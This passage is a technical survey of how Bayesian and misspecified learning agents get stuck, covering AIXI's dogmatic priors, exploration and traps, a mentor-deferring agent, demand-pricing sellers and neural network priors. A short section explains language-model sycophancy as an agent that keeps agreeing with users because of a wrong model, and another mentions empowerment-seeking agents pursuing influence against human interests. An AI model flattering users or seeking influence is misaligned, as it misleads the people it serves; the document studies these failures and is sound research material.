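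This partly answers the criticism. Appel and Kosoy observe that an agent with low regret against every model in its list will also take advantage of a friendly world, because several models can be true at once and the agent must do about as well as the most favourable true model allows. Suppose the first arm of the interval bandit gives a reward with probability 0.7 at every step, and the list includes a model on which this probability never falls below 0.65. The agent must then eventually average at least about 0.65 per step, and can no longer settle for a guaranteed 0.4. The agent in Aryal and colleagues' experiment had only one model, so it had nothing to learn.

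Appel and Kosoy acknowledge that their upper and lower bounds do not meet and that their algorithm for the episodic problems is not computationally efficient. The bounds also assume rewards between 0 and 1. Rewards in the trap bandit span 1,001 units, so a regret of √T on the 0-to-1 scale becomes 1001 · √T. Even without its other factors, the bound on average regret takes more than six million pulls to fall below 0.4 per pull, the amount an agent loses by always choosing the worse arm in a safe world.

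More pulls would not remove the underlying conflict. If the list includes the safe world as a separate model, low regret against that model requires the agent to use the higher-reward arm when the world is safe. The agent can only find out whether the world is safe by pulling that arm, which sets off the trap in a risky world. The trap bandit is a mild case, since an agent that has lost 1,000 can in principle recover the loss. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes a harsher case with two environments. In the first, one opening move leads to the best possible outcome forever and the other leads to the worst. In the second, the moves are reversed. No policy has low regret in both environments. The essay adds that neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory has a good account of what an agent should do when some mistakes are permanent.

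## A prior that no experience corrects

In the trap bandit, a single catastrophe corrected the wrong prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), however, constructs a wrong prior that an agent can keep forever, because the prior leads the agent to avoid every action that could refute it. The result concerns AIXI, an agent designed to have no built-in blind spots.

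### AIXI and its prior

AIXI is an idealised Bayesian agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Its list of candidates contains every computable environment, so it can never exclude a computable truth. Its prior favours simple environments. If K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for an environment ν, the usual prior weight is

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)),

so each extra bit halves the weight. The weighted average of all the candidates is a single mixed environment, ξ, and AIXI takes whichever action has the highest expected reward in ξ. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The total is scaled so that a policy's value also lies between 0, for no reward ever again, and 1, for the maximum reward at every step. Theorists use AIXI as a model of a learner with unlimited computing power.

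AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by AIXI's own prior (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026). Another agent may still do better in any given environment.

The weights depend on the language the programs are written in. Formally, choosing a language means choosing a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program. The shortest description of a bizarre environment may be a million bits long on one machine and three bits long on another. Any choice that gives every computable environment some weight yields a universal prior, and AIXI's definition does not specify which to use.

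### The dogmatic prior

For any computable policy π, such as always pulling the steel lever, Leike and Hutter define an environment that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π. If the agent ever takes any other action, the reward is 0 at every step from then on. This environment is on AIXI's list because a program can check each action against π. A designer can choose a universal prior that gives it as much weight as they like.

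The dogmatic prior gives a weight of 1/2 to this punishing environment and ε/2 to ξ, where ε is a small positive number. With ε = 0.1, the weights are 0.5 and 0.05. They need not sum to 1, because only their 10:1 ratio affects the agent's choices. Since ξ contains every computable environment, each one keeps at least a twentieth of its weight in ξ, so the agent's prior is wrong but its model is not misspecified.

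As long as the agent follows π, the punishing environment copies ξ, so both hypotheses assign the same probability to everything the agent sees. Bayes' rule then multiplies both weights by the same likelihood, and their ratio stays at ten to one. The agent gives the punishing environment a probability of 1/(1 + ε) = 10/11 before its first action, and the same probability after a million actions.

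Now let V be the value that ξ predicts for continuing with π. The punishing environment predicts the same value, so V is also what the agent expects from conforming. If the agent deviates, it gets nothing in the punishing environment and at most 1 under ξ. Deviating is therefore worth at most

(10/11) × 0 + (1/11) × 1 = 0.1/1.1 ≈ 0.091.

Whenever V is above 0.1, the agent conforms. At the next step it faces the same ten-to-one ratio, and the argument applies again.

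With the steel and brass levers, V settles at about 0.5, the average reward from steel. Even if the agent knew that brass paid every time outside the punishing environment, it would value a switch to brass at 0.091 or less. If brass actually pays with probability 0.9, the agent loses an average of 0.4 per pull forever. Planning ahead led an ordinary Bayesian agent to try brass, but it does not help here because the expected punishment lasts as long as any plan.

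### How far the result reaches

A suitable prior of this kind makes AIXI imitate any computable policy π as closely as desired. Suppose each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. Everything after step 44 then makes up less than 1% of the total value. There are finitely many histories of 44 steps, and π has positive expected value after each of them, so the designer can choose an ε below the smallest of these values. The agent then copies π for all 44 steps, and its value in every environment is within 0.01 of π's.

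The policy can be very poor. Leike and Hutter consider a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, and a policy that gets only every third bit right. A dogmatic prior for this policy keeps AIXI's average reward at 1/3, which is worse than guessing at random. An agent that cares only about the next reward does not get stuck following the policy, because it expects almost no reward from doing so on the steps where the policy gives a wrong answer.

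The result also undermines a proposed measure of intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter defined a policy's intelligence as its average value over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same prior as the measure. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if the measure uses a different prior. They also prove that under some universal priors, doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence because it depends on the choice of universal Turing machine.

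AIXI can still switch levers under the theorem. If the steel lever broke and V fell to 0.02, trying brass could be worth up to 0.091, and the agent might well switch. A single payout from brass would then permanently refute the punishing environment. The dogma is therefore secure only as long as the policy it protects has a reasonable expected reward, because an agent that expects almost nothing gives up little by trying something else.

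The construction is also adversarial, because someone has to pick out π and build a prior around it. Leike and Hutter call the resulting machines unnatural, but they have no definition of a natural one. One could require that the chosen machine and some reference machine can each simulate the other with a short translation program, but this only moves the problem to the choice of the reference machine. The requirement might not exclude much either. For ε = 0.1, the program that simulates the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one needs only 4 extra bits. The program for the other direction is at most a constant longer than a description of π, ε and the ordinary machine. A limit on length would therefore rule out elaborate dogmas more easily than simple ones such as "always pull steel".

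Universal priors contain another possible source of pessimism. Some candidate programs stop producing percepts, and theorists sometimes interpret the missing probability as a chance of death. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) argue that it is just as natural to interpret it as total ignorance about what comes next. This would not remove the dogmatic prior, whose punishing environment specifies zero reward forever.

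A Bayesian agent's policy becomes optimal under any prior that gives the true environment some weight, provided that every environment it considers is finite and always lets it return to any situation, and that it looks further ahead as time goes on. None of these environments can punish the agent permanently. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds that the agent must keep looking further ahead, because with a fixed horizon, a long enough punishment has the same effect as a permanent one.

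### Stuck without an adversary

A Bayesian agent can also stop learning under a prior that was not designed to mislead it. Laurent Orseau proved that for any prior over all computable environments, there is some environment in which the agent eventually settles for less reward than it could get. He called this the "good enough effect".

The proof starts with an environment in which a safe action gives a reward of 1/2 and exploring leads only to a long run of zeros. The agent's forecasts for its own policy become accurate, so it cannot keep falsely expecting a gain from exploring, and after some step it stops exploring. Another computable environment is identical up to that step but rewards exploration afterwards. The agent behaves the same way there, and the value of its policy stays 1/2 below the optimum forever.

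Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) give a numerical example in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the second action always giving 0, and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each starting step i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step.

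At step 0, the chance that the second action already pays is 1/4. Trying it once is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying, so the agent should explore early on. Suppose it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the action never pays rises to 102/103, and a further try is worth at most

(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455.

This is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries again. By the same calculation, a single failed try at step 9 or later ends exploration. If the action starts to give reward at step 101, the agent misses half the available reward from then on. Nothing is obviously wrong with this prior, and Cohen and colleagues say that giving up "seems like reasonable behavior" given the possible downsides of exploring.

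*From AGI to ASI* likewise describes AIXI as an agent that stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about its environment. This is true of the agent in Cohen and colleagues' example, which becomes certain through failed attempts, whereas the dogmatic agent's certainty comes entirely from its prior.

### Prediction survives a bad prior

A bad universal prior does much less harm to an agent that only predicts. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting sequences with such a prior. On any deterministic computable sequence of bits, the number of wrong predictions is at most a constant multiple of the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence. Changing the machine that defines the prior changes that length by at most a constant, since a program for one machine runs on another with a fixed translation program in front of it. The bound on errors therefore also changes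 by at most a constant.

The dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1 cuts each environment's weight w by at most a factor of 20. For deterministic sequences, this raises the upper bound on a predictor's mistakes, log₂(1/w), by at most log₂ 20, or about four. The same cut can reduce an acting agent's reward by 0.4 on every pull.

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem guarantees that AIXI's forecasts converge to the truth along its own path, but the dogmatic agent never pulls brass. A predictor that watched someone else pull brass would soon discard the punishing environment. Leike and Hutter show that no result for AIXI can match the one for prediction, because changing the universal Turing machine can make the agent lose almost all the reward it could have had.

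### Exploration as a repair

Because the agent gets stuck for lack of data, the obvious remedy is to make it explore more than is optimal under its prior. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp adds periods of exploration to a Bayesian agent. The agent calculates how much it expects exploring to change its posterior, measured by KL divergence. When this expected information gain exceeds a threshold, which falls over time, the agent explores for a while and ignores reward.

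In the lever example, learning for certain whether the punishing environment is real would give the dogmatic agent about 0.44 bits of information. This amount stays the same while the agent conforms, because the ten-to-one odds do not change, but the threshold for exploring falls. The agent therefore eventually pulls the brass lever, and the first payout rules out the punishing environment. Lattimore proved that under any universal prior, the average gap between the value of BayesExp's policy and the best possible value goes to zero, provided that the agent's planning horizon does not grow too fast.

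Optimism is a simpler remedy. An optimistic agent acts on the most favourable hypothesis that the data have not ruled out, which is the reverse of the worst-case rule. It would try brass because brass might be excellent. Cohen and colleagues note that the guarantees for optimism cover a narrower set of environments.

Thompson sampling explores because it acts on one randomly drawn candidate environment at a time. With ε = 0.1, it draws the punishing environment in ten periods out of eleven and pulls steel. In the remaining periods, it draws an ordinary candidate and sometimes tries brass. Leike and colleagues proved that the expected gap between Thompson sampling's value and the best possible value goes to zero under any prior that gives the true environment some weight.

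Their theorem does not bound how long this takes, and with some priors it can take very long. Leike and colleagues point out that a universal prior can put nearly all its weight on a single averaged environment. Thompson sampling then draws that environment almost every time and acts like the ordinary Bayesian agent. If the averaged environment is dogmatic, the agent conforms to the dogma for most of any realistic lifetime.

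Exploration also reduces reward when the prior is good. Leike and colleagues describe a family of 100 bandits, each with 101 arms. The first arm gives a reward of 0.99 in every bandit. One other arm, different in each bandit, gives 1, and the rest give 0. A Bayesian agent that assigns equal probability to all 100 bandits keeps pulling the first arm and has a regret of 1 over 100 pulls. Thompson sampling searches for the best arm and has a regret of about 50.

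In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) extend AIXI to agents that predict their own actions as well as their percepts. They name the dogmatic prior as a notable case in which AIXI fails to become optimal, and say that exploration such as Thompson sampling alleviates the problem.

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) argues that practical approximations of AIXI can get stuck without a drive towards varied experience, but that AIXI's exhaustive lookahead implicitly solves exploration. The dogmatic prior is a counterexample to the second claim, since considering every possible future does not help an agent that weights those futures wrongly. For the approximations, the paper proposes empowerment, which rewards an agent for reaching situations where its actions have more influence over what happens next. The paper also acknowledges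 that an advanced agent might pursue this influence in ways that conflict with human interests.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, use the simplest form of exploration, acting at random at a small constant rate. Their agent, AIQI, has no model of the environment. It predicts its future reward for each available action and usually picks the action with the highest prediction. They prove that the value of its policy eventually stays within any chosen tolerance of the best possible value. For a tolerance of 0.1 and a discount of 0.9 per step, the proof requires the rate of random actions to be no more than one in 1,000 steps. For any tolerance below 1/4, no deterministic policy meets this standard in every computable environment, so some randomness is necessary.

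Kim and Lee's proof assumes that the agent's prior gives some weight to the true distribution of its own future rewards. This is a demanding assumption, because those rewards depend on how the agent will behave. They also prove that the same random exploration works for Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts its own later actions and does keep a model of the environment. That result bears directly on the dogmatic prior, because a Self-AIXI agent that sometimes pulls a lever at random will eventually pull the brass one.

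### When exploring is fatal

All these remedies make the agent take actions that are disastrous under the dogmatic prior, and sometimes those actions really are disastrous. Suppose one of two actions permanently reduces the agent's reward to zero. An agent that acts at random once in 1,000 steps will take that action once in 2,000 steps on average, however well it has learned to avoid it.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the danger is general for asymptotically optimal agents, meaning agents whose policy's value converges, in every computable environment, to the best value still available. They assume that no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximal reward forever. Under that assumption, for any event, such an agent will with probability one either cause it or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed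 or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself.

The proof is similar to the argument for the dogmatic prior, but it uses an imaginary heaven instead of an imaginary hell. The dogmatic agent never deviates because it gives too much weight to the hell, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent keeps taking risks because it can never rule out the heaven. Suppose the agent has tried some dangerous course of action n times and stops. There is a computable environment that is identical to the true one so far but gives the maximum reward forever after the next try. An agent that must become optimal in every computable environment has to test this possibility, so it tries again, and the same argument applies after every further try. If each try carries at least some fixed chance of destruction, the probability of surviving them all is zero.

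Asymptotic optimality does not count the loss from entering a trap, because it compares the agent with the best policy from its current position. In a trap where every action gives zero reward, every policy is optimal. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* states the choice: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal."

Cohen and colleagues propose giving up asymptotic optimality and leaving exploration to a mentor, who might be a human. Their agent, Mentee, follows its Bayesian policy most of the time. Otherwise it defers to the mentor, more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. In the limit, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers goes to zero. In a simple simulated environment with traps and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents.

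The guarantee depends on the mentor's policy, which must avoid fatal mistakes and be on Mentee's list of candidate policies. In the lever example, if the mentor sometimes pulls brass, the first reward from it would correct Mentee's dogmatic prior. If the mentor also pulls only steel, Mentee matches the mentor's reward but may never learn what reward brass gives.

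## A pricing agent whose models are all wrong

*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) studies a seller that chooses between two models of demand, both of which misjudge how strongly customers react to price. The seller therefore has no true model on its list, whereas the agents in the trap bandit and under the dogmatic prior had one but gave it too little weight. Depending on the true demand, the seller may settle permanently on one of two prices, possibly the worse one, or keep switching between them however much data it collects.

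### Two models with the same wrong slope

In each period, the seller sets a price p and sells a quantity

z = ω − βp + ε.

The intercept ω is the average demand at a price of zero, the slope β is the number of sales lost when the price rises by one, and ε is normally distributed noise with a variance of 1. The seller has no costs, so its reward is its revenue, p × z. It assumes a slope b that differs from β and never revises it. Its two models share the slope b and differ only in the intercept. A model with intercept w predicts an average revenue of p(w − bp). This is highest at p = w/(2b), so the optimal price is higher under the model with the larger intercept.

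The seller uses Thompson sampling, so in each period it charges the price that the model it has drawn recommends.

The numbers for this seller are illustrative and do not come from the paper. The assumed slope is 1, and the two intercepts are 12 and 8. The best price is then 6 under the high-demand model and 4 under the low-demand model. At a price of 6, the models forecast sales of 6 and 2. At a price of 4, they forecast 8 and 4.

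The log-odds of the high-demand model are the natural logarithm of its odds against the low-demand model, so they are zero at even odds and positive when the seller favours high demand. Each period's sales add the logarithm of the likelihood ratio to this number. The average amount added at a given price is the evidence drift Δ(p), which is the difference between the two models' KL divergences from the true distribution of sales:

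Δ(p) = D(true ‖ low) − D(true ‖ high).

For normal distributions with a variance of 1, the KL divergence is half the squared difference between the averages. If g is the true average of sales at price p, and h and l are the forecasts of the high-demand and low-demand models, then

Δ(p) = ½(g − l)² − ½(g − h)² = (h − l) · (g − (h + l)/2).

In the example, h − l is 4 at every price, so the drift is four times the gap between average sales and the midpoint of the two forecasts. At a price of 4 the midpoint is 6, and at a price of 6 it is 4. The drift favours the high-demand model when average sales are above the midpoint and the low-demand model when they are below it.

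Substituting the demand equation gives

Δ(p) = 4 · (ω − 10 + (1 − β)p).

If the assumed slope were right, the last term would be zero and the evidence would favour the same model at both prices. Because the slope is wrong, the evidence depends on the price, which the seller chooses based on its own belief.

### Three regimes

If both models recommended the same price, the seller would always charge it and come to believe whichever model fits better at that price, but its revenue would be the same either way. When the models disagree, Dai and colleagues show that the outcome depends on the signs of the drift at the two prices. Here are three possible markets for the same seller.

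| True slope and intercept | Average sales at 6 and at 4 | Drift at 6 and at 4 | Revenue at 6 and at 4 | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 7.5 | 4.5 and 5.5 | +2 and −2 | 27 and 22 | Self-confirming |
| 0.5 and 6 | 3 and 4 | −4 and −8 | 18 and 16 | Low-demand model dominant |
| 1.5 and 12.5 | 3.5 and 6.5 | −2 and +2 | 21 and 26 | Self-defeating |

The self-confirming regime can arise only if the seller overestimates customers' sensitivity to price, and the self-defeating regime only if it underestimates it. With a true slope of 0.5, the self-confirming regime requires an intercept between 7 and 8. With a true slope of 1.5, the self-defeating regime requires one between 12 and 13. Outside these ranges, one model dominates because it fits better at both prices. The width of each range is the error in the slope times the gap between the two prices, so a larger error makes these regimes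 more likely.

### Locking into a price

In the self-confirming market, sales at a price of 6 average 4.5. The high-demand model's forecast is off by 1.5 and the low-demand model's by 2.5, so the evidence favours the high-demand model, which recommended that price. At a price of 4, sales average 5.5 and the errors are swapped, so the evidence favours the low-demand model, which recommended 4.

Dai and colleagues prove that the posterior then converges to certainty in one model or the other, and that early random fluctuations determine which. The example is symmetric, so a seller that starts with even odds is equally likely to end up at either price. If it ends up at 4, it earns 22 per period instead of 27. Both are below the best possible revenue, about 28.1 at a price of 7.5.

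Ten typical periods at a price of 4 shift the log-odds by about 20, enough to turn even odds into roughly 485 million to 1. Thompson sampling explores only to the extent that the posterior is uncertain, so the seller practically never tries the higher price again.

Forced exploration does not help here, although it was enough to correct the dogmatic prior. Suppose the seller must charge 6 in a random 5% of periods. While it believes in low demand, its average drift is 0.95 × (−2) + 0.05 × 2 = −1.8 per period, so it still becomes more and more certain of the low-demand model. The sales at 6 contradict that model, but the far more numerous sales at 4 outweigh them.

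Unlike the dogmatic agent, whose data fitted its beliefs perfectly, this seller averages sales of 5.5 units at a price of 4, when the model it is certain of predicts 4 units. After 100 periods, this gap is about 15 standard errors. Bayes' rule does not reduce the seller's certainty because it only compares the candidate models with each other, and the high-demand model's forecast of 8 units is even further off.

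The chance of locking into each action has no simple formula. Dai and colleagues' main theorem defines it through an equation that must hold across all possible log-odds. An appendix gives the chance for action 1 as −Δ₂/(Δ₁ − Δ₂), where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the drifts under the two actions, but that expression is the belief in the first model at which the average drift is zero. In the paper's simulated example, the drifts are 1.2 and −0.4, so the expression equals 0.25. An agent that starts with even odds is above that threshold, and the noise is the same for both actions, so it must lock into action 1 more than half the time.

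### A dominant model can still be wrong

When one model fits better at both prices, the seller becomes certain of it from any starting belief that leaves both models possible. In their summary for two actions, Dai and colleagues say there is no long-run regret in this case, which is correct only if that model recommends the better action. Their results for larger sets of models allow for the possibility that it recommends a worse one.

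In the illustrative market with a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 6, the low-demand model dominates and the seller settles on a price of 4. It sells 4 units on average, as the model predicts. A price of 6 would earn 18 per period instead of 16, but the low-demand model predicts only 12. The seller cannot detect this error from its sales at a price of 4. A model can therefore fit the data better than a rival and still recommend the worse action.

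### Never settling

In the self-defeating market, customers are more sensitive to price than the seller assumes. The best price under the high-demand model is 6, but at that price the seller sells 3.5 units on average, which is closer to the low-demand forecast of 2 than to the high-demand forecast of 6. The best price under the low-demand model is 4, but at that price the seller sells 6.5 units on average, which is closer to the high-demand forecast of 8 than to the low-demand forecast of 4.

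Suppose the seller starts with even odds, charges 6 and sells exactly the average amount. Its log-odds fall by 2, so its probability for low demand rises to 88%. It will now probably charge 4, and average sales at that price bring it back to even odds. Sales are noisy, so the change in log-odds has a standard deviation of 4 per period. If the seller charges 6 and sells one unit less than average, it goes from even odds to about 400 to 1 for low demand. That confidence doesn't last, because charging the lower price then produces evidence for high demand.

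Dai and colleagues prove that the posterior never converges to a fixed belief in this regime. Its probability distribution does converge, so the share of time that the seller spends at each level of belief becomes stable. This also determines how often it charges each price. In the long run the log-odds have no upward or downward trend, so the average drift must be zero. If α is the share of periods at a price of 6,

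α · (−2) + (1 − α) · 2 = 0,

which gives α = ½. The seller earns an average of 23.5 per period, 2.5 less than if it always charged 4, and this loss continues forever.

More data does not help because the evidence from the two prices cancels out. After 1,000 periods, about 500 at each price, the evidence from the price of 6 has moved the log-odds by about −1,000 and the evidence from the price of 4 has moved them by about +1,000.

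If an observer with the same two models learned from the records of a shop that charged 6 in a fixed 60% of periods, its log-odds would drift by an average of 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × 2 = −0.4 per period, and it would become certain of low demand. If the shop charged each price half the time, the observer's log-odds would wander with no average drift, like those of the agent that considered only biases of 1/4 and 3/4 for a fair coin. The seller's log-odds neither drift steadily nor wander off, because whenever the seller leans towards one model, it charges that model's price more often and collects more evidence against that model.

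The pattern does not require Thompson sampling. Dai and colleagues point out that the signs of the drifts depend on the true demand and the candidate models, whatever rule the agent uses to act on its posterior. A greedy seller restricted to these two prices would charge 6 whenever it thought high demand more likely than low demand, and it would also keep switching. The rule affects how long each phase lasts and, in the self-confirming regime, how likely the agent is to settle on each price.

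### From passive data to Berk–Nash equilibrium

Robert Berk proved the older result, for an observer, in 1966. When data come from a fixed source, a misspecified posterior moves towards the candidate with the smallest KL divergence. His theorem does not cover an agent whose actions change the source of its data.

Nyarko (1991), in *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles*, also studied a monopolist that learns about demand. As *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021) describes it, the monopolist tries to estimate the slope of demand, but its prior excludes the true slope. Nyarko showed that its behaviour can cycle forever.

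*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014; final version 2016) gives a general account of where such agents can settle. For a single agent, a Berk–Nash equilibrium is a policy paired with a belief. The policy must be optimal under the belief, and the belief must give probability only to the candidate models that best fit the data produced by that policy, as measured by KL divergence. Even the best-fitting candidates may fit poorly.

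Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour converges, it converges to such an equilibrium, but they do not prove that it must converge. In the self-confirming market, charging 4 while certain of low demand is a Berk–Nash equilibrium, and so is charging 6 while certain of high demand. In the self-defeating market, neither price alone can be an equilibrium, but there is one in which the seller tosses a fair coin to choose between them. Both models then fit the data equally well, so even odds are an admissible belief, and under that belief both prices have the same expected revenue.

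The Thompson-sampling seller charges each price as often as in that equilibrium, but its belief keeps swinging between the models. Dai and colleagues therefore place their result outside the Berk–Nash framework, which describes an agent whose belief has settled.

Xu and colleagues use the same framework to explain sycophancy in language models. They assume that in all of the agent's models, users approve of agreement with probability θ and of honesty with probability 1 − θ. Suppose, for illustration, that users actually approve of agreement 60% of the time and of honesty 80% of the time. An agent that always agrees learns that θ is 0.6, infers that users would approve of honesty only 40% of the time, and keeps agreeing. If the true rates are instead 30% for agreement and 40% for honesty, an agent that always agrees expects 70% approval for honesty, so it switches. It then sees 40% approval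 for honesty, expects 60% for agreement, and switches back.

In this analysis, an agent with a correct model becomes honest whenever users approve of honesty more often than of agreement. The misspecified agent is sure to become honest only if users approve of honesty more than half the time and of agreement less than half the time. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumed trade-off, since an agent that could learn the two approval rates separately would not need the stricter condition.

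### More candidates

The seller's trouble also depends on having only two candidates. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) proved that beliefs and actions converge in a class of misspecified problems where the unknown quantity and the possible actions vary continuously and one number can summarise the agent's belief. A seller that keeps the wrong slope of 1 but considers every possible intercept is an example. If it repeatedly charges p, it estimates an intercept of ω + (1 − β)p and then moves to half that figure. This process settles at

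p = ω/(1 + β),

which is 5 in both the self-confirming and the self-defeating markets above. The seller earns 25 per period in each. In the self-defeating market, that is better than the 23.5 from endless switching and only slightly below the best possible revenue of 26.04. The wrong slope still costs something, but the seller's forecast at a price of 5 is exactly right, so its sales no longer show that anything is wrong.

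Dai and colleagues' results cover only finite sets of models, and the researchers leave continuous sets as an open problem for their method. Their classification is complete for two models and two actions. With more models, they track the log-odds of each model against a reference model. Each model's preferred action shifts these log-odds in some average direction, and the overall drift is the average of these directions, weighted by the posterior. If no weighting makes the drift zero, the posterior approaches the boundary, where at least one model has zero probability, and the same analysis can be repeated for the remaining models. If some weighting does make the drift zero, their conditions are sufficient but not necessary for lasting fluctuation or for elimination, and some problems satisfy neither.

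Permanent fluctuation among all the candidate models becomes unlikely as their number grows. If the drifts are random and symmetric around zero, the chance that some mixture of the m models balances them is 2^(1 − m), or one in 512 for ten models. This does not rule out endless switching among a few remaining models. Real candidate models also tend to share assumptions, as the seller's two models share a slope, so their drifts may be far from random.

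### Testing for the problem

Dai and colleagues suggest that a firm first check whether its candidate models imply different best prices, then compute which model the evidence favours at each price. A firm in the self-defeating regime would then know that its learning algorithm is causing its prices to swing in a stable market.

The firm can run the first check using only the models, but the second depends on the true demand, which the firm has to estimate from sales. In the self-confirming market, average sales are 0.5 away from the midpoint of the forecasts at each price. Sixteen periods at each price give a standard error of 0.25, which is usually enough to identify the regime.

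But in the same 32 periods, a price of 6 also earned about 5 more per period than a price of 4, a difference of nearly three standard errors. The data also give the slope of demand, because average sales fell from 5.5 to 4.5 when the price rose by 2. A seller with these data could discard its two models and estimate a better price directly. The test is more useful when there are too many actions to try each one, or when the firm wants to know in advance whether its learning algorithm is likely to settle.

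### An agent that doubts its own models

A different approach is to build an agent that allows for the possibility that all its candidates are wrong. Lanzani, in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, proposes one that becomes more cautious when even its best model explains the data poorly. For each candidate model q, it values an action by

min over p of { expected reward under p + D(p ‖ q)/λ },

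and then averages these values using its posterior. The minimum works like an imaginary opponent who may replace q with any other distribution p but pays a penalty for moving away from q. If λ is close to zero, the penalty is prohibitive and the agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian. If λ is very large, the agent approaches a worst-case rule.

The agent sets λ from its own past data. It takes the average difference in log-likelihood per period between its best candidate and a much more flexible set of distributions, and divides it by a constant c. A smaller c makes the agent more cautious.

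Lanzani proves that, with a suitable c, this rule has two properties. First, the agent's long-run average reward is never much below the amount that some action guarantees whatever happens, whereas an ordinary Bayesian's can be. Second, if the agent's models are nearly right, its caution adds almost nothing to the losses that untested beliefs can already cause a Bayesian with a correct model. No rule that makes λ grow consistently faster or slower has both properties in every problem. If caution grows too slowly, the agent can settle only at a Berk–Nash equilibrium, and if caution grows too fast, the agent can settle only on a worst-case choice.

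This agent can also cycle between actions. Lanzani's example is a central bank that does not realise that an aggressive policy makes inflation more variable. Its models explain the results of a conservative policy well, so it worries less that they are wrong and switches to the aggressive policy. The models explain the results of that policy badly, so the bank becomes cautious again. Lanzani proves that the bank cannot settle on either policy when c is small enough.

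For the illustrative seller, whose sales are normally distributed, the rule assigns a value of pm − λp²/2 to a price p with a sales forecast m. A seller that is certain of high demand therefore values a price of 6 at 36 − 18λ and a price of 4 at 32 − 8λ, so it prefers 4 once λ exceeds 0.4. A seller that believes demand is low prefers 4 anyway.

In the self-defeating market, the best model's average KL divergence from the truth is at least 1.125, whatever mix of prices the seller charges. With c = 2, λ therefore stays above 0.56 in the long run and the seller always charges 4, which removes the loss of 2.5 per period. With c = 4, λ falls to 0.28 when the seller charges 4 for a long time. The seller then returns to 6, its models fit worse, and λ rises again. If the share of periods at each price converges, the seller charges 6 in about 24% of periods and loses about 1.2 per period.

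The same caution is harmful in the self-confirming market. With c = 2, the seller again always charges 4 and earns 22, while an ordinary Bayesian seller starting from even odds has an even chance of earning 27. The rule favours the lower price because revenue varies less there, whether or not that price is better.

Caution has similarly mixed effects in Lanzani's own applications. In one, workers think a progressive income tax is flat and therefore work too much. Caution reduces this mistake, because a higher income exposes them to more uncertainty about their tax. In another, buyers bid too low because they overlook that sellers with better goods ask for more. Caution can make them bid even lower, because they become less confident in their model and bidding nothing is the safest choice.

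In the market where the low-demand model dominates, the rule makes no difference in the long run. The model's forecasts at a price of 4 are exactly right, so λ falls to zero and the seller keeps losing 2 per period. Lanzani's guarantee allows this loss because the seller's only mistake concerns a price it no longer charges.

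## Neural network priors when the inputs change

The pricing agent had only two models, and both were wrong. A neural network has a different model for every setting of its weights, so it can usually represent a good answer. It can still fail when the inputs change, because the training data may leave many weights undetermined. Its predictions then depend on its prior and on whether it averages over the posterior or uses only the most probable weights.

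### A prior chosen for convenience

A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior distribution over its weights and updates it by Bayes' rule. The usual prior gives each weight an independent Gaussian distribution with mean zero and the same variance.

Designers rarely choose this Gaussian prior because they believe it. A single weight has no meaning on its own, so they cannot easily turn what they know about images or games into probabilities for weights. According to *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), the Gaussian is popular for its mathematical properties and its simple logarithm. For a weight w and a prior variance α², that logarithm is −w²/(2α²) plus a constant, so the prior penalizes the squares of the weights. Ordinary training often includes the same penalty, called weight decay. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) point out in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical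 Bayesian Neural Networks* that this default is not neutral, because a simple distribution over weights can imply a strange distribution over the functions the network computes.

Bayesian model averaging combines the predictions of all weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability. The alternative is to use only the setting with the highest posterior density, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) setting. Ordinary training with weight decay approximates the MAP setting.

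The most probable setting of the weights can be very atypical. Under a Gaussian prior with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the density of 100 independent weights is highest where all of them are zero. But a random draw almost always lies about 10 units from that point, since the squares of the weights add up to about 100. If the data don't constrain these weights, the MAP setting makes them all zero, while the average consists almost entirely of networks far from that setting.

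### Better on normal images, worse on pixelated ones

Nobody can compute the exact average for a realistic network. The most faithful approximation is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which moves through the possible weights like a ball rolling over a landscape. Given enough time, it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) applied HMC to an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The run took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data.

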